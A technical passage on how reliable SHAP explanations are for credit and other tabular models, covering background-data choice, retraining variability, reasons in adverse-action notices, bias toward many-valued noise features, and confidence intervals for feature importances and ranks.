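Hwang and colleagues wanted the same explainer for all five model types, so they used Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP rather than TreeSHAP, even on the tree models. Kernel SHAP samples sets of known features, and Permutation SHAP samples orders of the features. TreeSHAP samples neither, but its interventional version still depends on the background rows, and its path-dependent version depends on the covers, which change only when the tree does.

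Some of the Kernel SHAP results should still carry over to TreeSHAP. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so there are 1,022 sets of known features besides the empty and full ones. The study allowed Kernel SHAP 1,024 evaluations, enough to cover them all. The diabetes data have eight features and 254 such sets, and the limit of 256 was again enough. On these two datasets, Kernel SHAP should therefore return the exact interventional values for its background rows, the same values interventional TreeSHAP would compute for a decision tree's predicted probability. German Credit has 20 features and about a million sets, so Kernel SHAP had to sample them.

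In the study, using the whole training set as background to explain the neural networks eliminated the disagreement between runs on the diabetes data, but on German Credit 9% to 13% of comparisons still had different top-three features. The explainer's seed also does not control the sampling of feature sets. Some of the disagreement on German Credit that the study attributes to retraining may therefore come from the explainer.

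For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used the full training set as background. The table shows how often the top three features differed:

| How the 100 background rows were chosen | Different top three |
|---|---|
| At random | 6% |
| By a method that selects representative rows | 16% |
| As the centers of 100 clusters (k-means) | 89% |

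Explanations from two random draws can disagree only if at least one differs from the full-background explanation, so their top three features differed in at most about 12% of comparisons, far below the 49% for the transformer. The order of lower-ranked features varied more. For the decision tree and the two neural networks, disagreement measured by rank-biased overlap exceeded the study's threshold in 23% to 42% of comparisons.

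Cluster centers gave nearly the same explanation in every run, but it usually differed from the one computed with the full background data. Across all five model types, the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Cluster centers are averages of rows and can leave out unusual applicants, so using them changes the value function. Reproducibility alone is therefore a poor reason to choose them.

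In the study, distance almost never exceeded its threshold, while top-three overlap often did. This difference is partly due to the thresholds, which come from simulated noise. Replacing one of the top three features is enough to cross the overlap threshold. The distance threshold is so high that even the cluster centers stayed below it on average.

### Choosing the number of background rows

The noise from randomly drawn background rows shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022), using a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the SHAP values for systolic blood pressure from 271 to 24, close to the expected tenfold drop. In the global ranking, features in the middle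 changed places more than those at the top and bottom.

For an applicant, the number of background rows matters most when two reasons are nearly tied. If the average difference between their SHAP values equals the standard deviation of that difference across random 100-row backgrounds, about 16% of those backgrounds reverse their order. With 1,000 rows, fewer than one in a thousand would.

A lender that compares two models with interventional TreeSHAP should use the same background rows for both, though the result can still depend on which rows it chose. The lender could check for this by combining several models with several backgrounds, much as Caraker and colleagues combined data sets with model seeds in their simulation.

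### Equally good models, different reasons

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) studied how explanations change when only the model changes. Their term "model indeterminacy" covers both the Rashomon effect and the differences that a new seed alone can cause. To keep the explainer from adding variation, they used the same background rows and the same sampled feature sets for every model.

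The study formed two groups of models for each of three data sets. One group had 100 models with the same settings and different seeds. The other had the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could also differ in type and settings. The study explained each model's predictions for 1,000 people. The first two columns of results show how often two models disagreed about the top three features or the direction of their effects. The last two show how often a top-three feature raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

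| Data | Different top three, new seed | Different top three, best 36 | Opposite effect, new seed | Opposite effect, best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 51% | 79% | 2% | 37% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 2% | 11% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 0.2% | 13% |

Contradictions were rare when only the seed changed, but common among the best models for predicting credit card defaults. A past payment could count against an application in one model's explanation and in its favor in another's. Models whose predictions agreed did not reliably have explanations that agreed. Brunet and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, so the percentages may not apply to tree ensembles.

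Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different seeds on the same data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. Their AUC ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781. Credit limit ranked first in global importance in 96 models and second in the other four. A mid-ranked feature indicating whether a customer used revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15 to 61.

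The rankings as a whole were very similar. Lin and Wang report a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among many rankings, of 0.98, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models. But these are global rankings, which can stay stable while the reasons for individual applicants change.

### Reasons owed to an applicant

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored" by the lender, but does not prescribe a method for selecting them.

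This supports the view that the lender owes an explanation of the model it used, even if an equally accurate retrained model would have given other reasons. SHAP values averaged over retrained models could therefore make the notice less accurate, because they explain the averaged model. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender gives applicants a reason whose rank is unstable. That is sensible when choosing a model, but it does not justify leaving out a principal reason once the lender has used the model to make a decision.

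The reply does not justify randomness in the explainer, because the model and the application are the same in both runs. The applicant's reasons should not depend on which 100 rows the program drew. A lender with a tree model can remove this randomness by using TreeSHAP with a fixed background. It should also keep the model, the background rows and the TreeSHAP version on file, so that it can reproduce the notice if the applicant contests it.

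Even with a fixed background, the lender must choose which applicants to include in it. The official interpretation gives two example comparison groups: applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favor a comparison close to the passing mark, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Interventional TreeSHAP can make this comparison with a background of narrowly approved applicants, but the path-dependent version cannot because its covers describe the training population.

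*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes reasons in this way for boosted trees, by comparing a refused applicant with applicants who passed. It groups the features into six blocks, so exact Shapley values can be computed with 64 evaluations per comparison. The paper notes that exact values do not show that the comparison group is appropriate. A high value for a block also does not identify the field to name in the notice, because a high value for revolving credit, for example, could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

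Exact Shapley values can also be a poor guide to what an applicant should correct. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for credit history and credit use are 2 points each, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting credit use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

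Retraining matters again when the applicant acts on the notice. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes an applicant who is refused mainly because of a low salary and then earns more. By the next application, the lender may have retrained the model, and the main obstacle may now be the credit score. The original notice was accurate, but the higher salary may no longer be enough. In the paper's experiments, which used neural networks, training choices that hardly affected accuracy made explanations more stable after the data changed. A lender could likewise choose, among equally accurate tree models, a training procedure that keeps the reasons more stable from one update to the next. It could also tell applicants that the reasons apply to the current model and may change.

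## Simulated noise features: whether SHAP values converge to a population quantity

Exact SHAP values can mislead a researcher who wants to learn about a disease rather than the model, even if every retrained model gives the same ranking. Loecher (2020) demonstrated this with pure noise features in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*.

Each simulated data set had 120 rows, a yes-or-no outcome and five independent features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 distinct values. Only the two-valued feature affected the outcome, with a 35% chance of "yes" for one value and 65% for the other. In random forests trained on these data, the noise features with many values had inflated mean absolute SHAP values, which distorted the ranking. Gain did worse, giving the only informative feature the lowest average importance. When no feature affected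 the outcome, both SHAP and gain still favored those with many values.

Features with many values have an advantage in split selection because they offer more places to split. A two-valued feature allows one split, a feature with 20 ordered values allows 19, and a continuous feature in 120 rows allows up to 119. Training keeps the split that lowers the error most, so a feature with more candidate splits has more chances to look useful by accident. If each useless split had a 5% chance of looking significant, independently of the others, at least one of 19 would do so 62% of the time. Neighboring thresholds divide the rows in almost the same way, so the real probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

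Deep trees make the problem worse because they split until very few rows are left, and small groups contain more accidental patterns. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves an upper bound on gain's bias that is inversely proportional to the minimum leaf size. In its simulations, the bias of SHAP also grew with tree depth.

Retraining does not expose this bias, because a feature with many values has the same advantage in every sample and with every seed. A noise feature with many values can therefore keep a high rank through hundreds of retrainings.

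*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) describes a forest trained on real data to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, while ticket class was a distant fourth. Randomly scrambling the IDs hardly changed the spread of their SHAP values. These values describe the forest correctly, because the forest uses the ID. Loecher points out that favoring features with many values is a bias only if the goal is to learn about the world rather than the model.

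### Out-of-bag and shrunk SHAP values

Splits on noise fit chance patterns in the training rows, so one way to detect them is to use rows the tree did not train on. In a random forest, each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out some rows, called its out-of-bag rows. Out-of-bag SHAP explains each row using only the trees that did not train on it.

This reduced the passenger ID's importance but did not eliminate it. A tree that splits on the ID gives it a SHAP value for new rows too, and absolute values cannot cancel. In the 2020 paper, Loecher therefore multiplied each signed out-of-bag value by the row's outcome before averaging. Because the outcomes are 0 and 1, this keeps only the survivors' values. Noise splits raise the survivors' predictions about as often as they lower them, so the values canceled and the ID's importance disappeared.

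The 2023 paper proposes a different correction, which shrinks each feature's SHAP values according to how well they carry over to another model:

1. Divide the rows into two parts and train a forest on each.
2. Explain the rows of one part with both forests, only one of which has trained on them.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-sample SHAP values from the in-sample ones.
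4. Multiply the in-sample values by the slope of the line.

In a simulation with 240 rows and a stronger signal, the in-sample SHAP values explained 91% of the variance of the out-of-sample values for the informative feature, but at most 5% for each noise feature. Shrinkage therefore moves the noise features' values toward zero and barely changes those of the informative feature. A variant of the method compares in-bag with out-of-bag values and needs only one forest.

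Shrunk values no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. To restore the sum, Loecher multiplies all of a row's values by a common factor. When positive and negative values nearly cancel, this can make them larger in magnitude than they were before shrinkage. Suppose two features have SHAP values of 0.10 and −0.08, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.6. After shrinkage, the values are 0.050 and −0.048. Their sum is 0.002 instead of 0.02, so the factor is 10, and the final values are 0.50 and −0.48, five and six times the original values.

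### Telling signal from noise

A harder test uses 50 independent features. The first has two distinct values, the second has three, and so on up to 51 for the last. Five of the first ten features affect the outcome, and the other 45 are noise, so most of the noise features have more values than any informative one. The score is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen noise feature, so guessing would score 0.5.

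Loecher reported results for this test in 2023, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* repeated it in 2026:

| Importance measure | AUC, 2023 | AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunk SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic intervals | – | 0.83 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | – |
| Gain | 0.10 | – |

Adding a few imaginary rows to the leaves gives an interval for each SHAP value. The pessimistic score averages the endpoint closest to zero from each interval. This penalizes features whose importance depends on small leaves, but it does not measure whether that importance carries over to new data.

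Shrinkage went from the best of the SHAP methods in the 2023 results to the worst in the 2026 results, but neither set is firm enough to settle how it ranks. The 2026 figures average only five simulated data sets. With five informative and 45 noise features, the AUC from one data set has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so an average over five has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing the methods on the same data removes some of this noise, but a difference of 0.01 between plain SHAP and the pessimistic score is no evidence of an improvement. The 2023 figures, except the 0.89 for shrinkage, are identical to those in Loecher's 2020 paper, which used 1,000 rows, although the 2023 paper describes data with 2,000 rows. The shrinkage result may therefore come from a different simulation than the others.

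Plain SHAP also did much better in 2026, possibly because the trees had larger leaves. Loecher's forests had leaves as small as a single row. If the 2026 forests used that paper's usual minimum of 5 to 20 rows per leaf, they had fewer opportunities to split on noise. Out-of-bag SHAP beat plain SHAP both times, so on this evidence it is the safer of the two corrections.

### Two population quantities

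Statistical consistency requires a fixed quantity to converge to, and there are two candidates. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the interventional value functions

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat\mu(x_S, X_{-S})] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\mu_0(x_S, X_{-S})],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the fitted model and $\mu_0$ is the true regression function, the average outcome among all cases with the same features. For an independent noise feature, $\mu_0$ is the same whatever the feature's value, so its true SHAP value is 0 for every row. The forest's function does vary with the feature, so the model's own SHAP values are not 0, and no amount of background data will make them so.

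The analyst needs only the distribution of the features to estimate the fitted model's SHAP values. Interventional estimates from random background rows converge to the correct values because each estimate is an average over those rows. Path-dependent estimates may converge to incorrect values, as Liu and colleagues prove with a small example.

Two features can each be low or high. Both are low in 20% of cases and both are high in 60%, while each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. A tree outputs 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't, so its average output is 7. It splits on the first feature at the root. Take a case with two low values and suppose only the first is known. TreeSHAP follows the low branch, where two thirds of the rows also have a low second feature, and returns $10 \times 2/3 - 5 \times 1/3 = 5$. The interventional average uses the share of low values in the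 whole population, 30%, and gives $10 \times 0.3 - 5 \times 0.7 = -0.5$. With only the second feature known, both methods return −0.5. The SHAP value of the first feature is therefore

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(5-7) + (10+0.5)\bigr] = 4.25 \quad\text{instead of}\quad \tfrac12\bigl[(-0.5-7) + (10+0.5)\bigr] = 1.5.$$

More data makes the covers more precise, but the share in the low branch converges to two thirds, not 30%, so the SHAP value converges to 4.25. For a tree that computes the same function but splits on the second feature first, it converges to −1.25.

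### How FastPD fixes the shares

FastPD, the method by Liu and colleagues that processes the background rows only once, counts the shares directly. For each leaf and each subset of the features on its path, it records how many background rows would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on those features.

In the symmetric fever-and-cough data, 400 of the 1,000 patients reach the leaf with value 80. Without the fever split, all 500 patients with a cough would reach it, and without the cough split, all 500 with a fever would. To explain a patient with both symptoms when only the fever is known, FastPD looks up the count without the fever split and returns 80 × 500/1,000 = 40. This is the correct interventional value, whereas path-dependent TreeSHAP returned 64.

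The number of sets can double with every new feature on a path, so FastPD suits shallow trees. For an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5, FastPD took 1.3 seconds to explain 8,000 rows using the same 8,000 rows as background data, while interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also measured the errors on simulated data with a correlation of 0.3 between two features. FastPD's error fell as they added background rows, but the path-dependent error did not. Even without correlation, the path-dependent version was less accurate, because at each split it uses only the rows that reached that split. On 96 real data sets, they compared the importance of the leading main effects and interactions. The path-dependent results differed from those of FastPD by more than 30% in 33 data sets. Limiting FastPD to 100 background rows caused differences that large in nine.

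None of this guarantees convergence to the SHAP values of $\mu_0$. With $n$ background rows, the error in the value function is at most

$$\sup_x \bigl|\hat\mu(x) - \mu_0(x)\bigr| + \Bigl|\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mu_0\bigl(x_S, X^{(i)}_{-S}\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\,[\mu_0(x_S, X_{-S})]\Bigr|.$$

The sum on the right approaches the expectation as $n$ grows. The other term is the model's largest error at any input, which must also go to zero. This is a much stricter requirement than good accuracy on test data, because it includes rows that combine feature values from different people, such as a toddler with an adult's weight. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, FastPD tracked the fitted model well, but the model itself had moved away from the true function.

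### Confidence intervals for mean squared SHAP

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for two measures of global importance under $\mu_0$, the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value. If these are estimated by averaging the absolute values or squares of a fitted model's SHAP values, errors in the SHAP values do not cancel across rows. For example, if an irrelevant feature's estimated values are 2 points too high in half the rows and 2 points too low in the other half, their average is 0 but their mean absolute value is 2. For the usual confidence interval to be valid, these errors would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is generally impossible even for a simple model of the correct form.

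The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the error. For the mean squared value, take two random rows, $X$ to explain and $X'$ as background, with outcome $Y'$ for the background row. Their contribution is

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\bigl[\psi(X,X') - \hat\phi(X)\bigr] + \hat\alpha(X')\bigl[Y' - \hat\mu(X')\bigr].$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value, and $\psi$ is the value that $\hat\mu$ gives when $X'$ is the only background row. Suppose the true SHAP value is 5 and the estimate is 6. Squaring the estimate gives 36 instead of 25. If $\hat\mu$ is accurate, $\psi$ averages 5, so the correction averages 12 × (5 − 6) = −12 and the result averages 24. The correction reduces the error from 11 to 1, which is the square of the original error in the SHAP value.

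The last term corrects for errors in $\hat\mu$ by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. SHAP evaluates the model on hybrid rows, which have no outcomes, so the weight $\hat\alpha$ accounts for how common each combination of features would be if people's features were mixed at random. The final estimate averages over all pairs of rows, using each row both as the explained row and as background. It is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a standard confidence interval.

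The proof assumes bounded outcomes and models fitted on separate data. The errors in the estimated SHAP values must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and products of the other errors must meet similar conditions. Hybrid rows must also resemble real ones, meaning that the ratio of hybrid to real probability density at the same values must have a finite moment of order slightly above two. Two normally distributed features satisfy this condition, which Whitehouse and colleagues call mild, only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. Bounded features can meet it at higher correlations, though not if one is an exact copy of another.

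### The absolute value near zero

Most software reports the mean absolute SHAP value, which is harder to estimate. The correction for the square used the slope of $\phi^2$, which is $2\phi$ and changes smoothly. The slope of $|\phi|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and is undefined there. If a SHAP value is 0.001 and its estimate is −0.001, the correction has the wrong sign. Values at or near zero are common because a feature can be irrelevant for part of the population.

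Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function

$$|\phi|\,\tanh(\beta|\phi|).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to 0 for small inputs and close to 1 for large ones. With $\beta = 100$, a SHAP value of 0.05 stays at 0.05, while 0.002 becomes 0.0004. A larger $\beta$ brings the function closer to the absolute value but sharpens the bend at zero, so the analyst must control how fast $\beta$ grows with the sample size $n$. If SHAP values other than exact zeros do not cluster near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and more slowly than $n^{1/2}$ for the interval to be valid for the true mean absolute value as well as the smoothed one.

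This requires the errors in the model's SHAP values to shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$, instead of $n^{-1/4}$, even with the slowest permitted growth of $\beta$. With 16 times as many rows, the errors would have to fall to about a third of their original size rather than half.

The normal approximation fails for a pure noise feature because its true SHAP values are all zero, which leaves the leading term of the estimate with no variance. Setting a minimum for the estimated variance keeps the confidence interval valid but makes it wider than necessary. The method can therefore show that a noise feature's importance is small, but it is a weak test of whether the importance is exactly zero.

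### Confidence intervals for ranks

Analysts often care more about how features rank than about their exact importances. *Confident Feature Ranking*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, gives confidence intervals for the ranks a fixed model's features would have if one could explain infinitely many rows.

Neuhof and Benjamini use an XGBoost model of demand for shared bicycles in Washington, D.C. as their example. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows and ranked the features in each. The order of month and working day varied between samples. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%.

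For a single sample, the method compares every pair of features. It takes the difference between their absolute SHAP values in each row and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be zero. Seven features require 42 one-sided tests, so Holm's procedure raises the p-values to limit the chance of even one false conclusion. The best possible rank of a feature is one more than the number of features that are significantly more important. The worst possible rank is seven minus the number that are significantly less important. These are the results for one sample of 50 rows, at a confidence level of 90% for all the intervals together:

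| Feature | Global importance | Rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Temperature ranks significantly above month, but working day could be on either side of both. The intervals were narrower with 1,000 rows.

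In most of the simulations, the intervals contained all the true ranks nearly 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. They failed when a few rows had extremely large SHAP values. In one such case, all the intervals contained the true ranks in only 8% of samples with 100 rows and 1% of samples with 3,000 rows. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a more robust test for such data.

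### Rows explained, background rows and training rows

A narrow interval can give false confidence if it leaves out the main source of variation. The table shows which sources each method covers.

| Method | Rows explained | Background rows | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastPD | Not covered | Error shrinks with more rows, but no interval | Not covered |
| Rank intervals for one model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
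| Rank intervals over retrained models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the training sets are independent |
| Intervals for mean absolute or squared SHAP under $\mu_0$ | Covered | Covered | Covered if model errors shrink fast enough |

Neuhof and Benjamini get rank intervals that reflect retraining by applying the same procedure to the importances from several models, treating each model as one observation. They trained 10 and then 40 random forests, each on 3,000 rows, to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data, which has 6,172 records. All the forests had similar accuracy. They measured permutation importance on a fixed set of 600 rows, but the procedure would work the same way with mean absolute SHAP values. With 10 models, many ranks remained uncertain.

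Two training sets of 3,000 rows from these data share about half their rows, so the models are not independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow for models trained on entirely new defendants.
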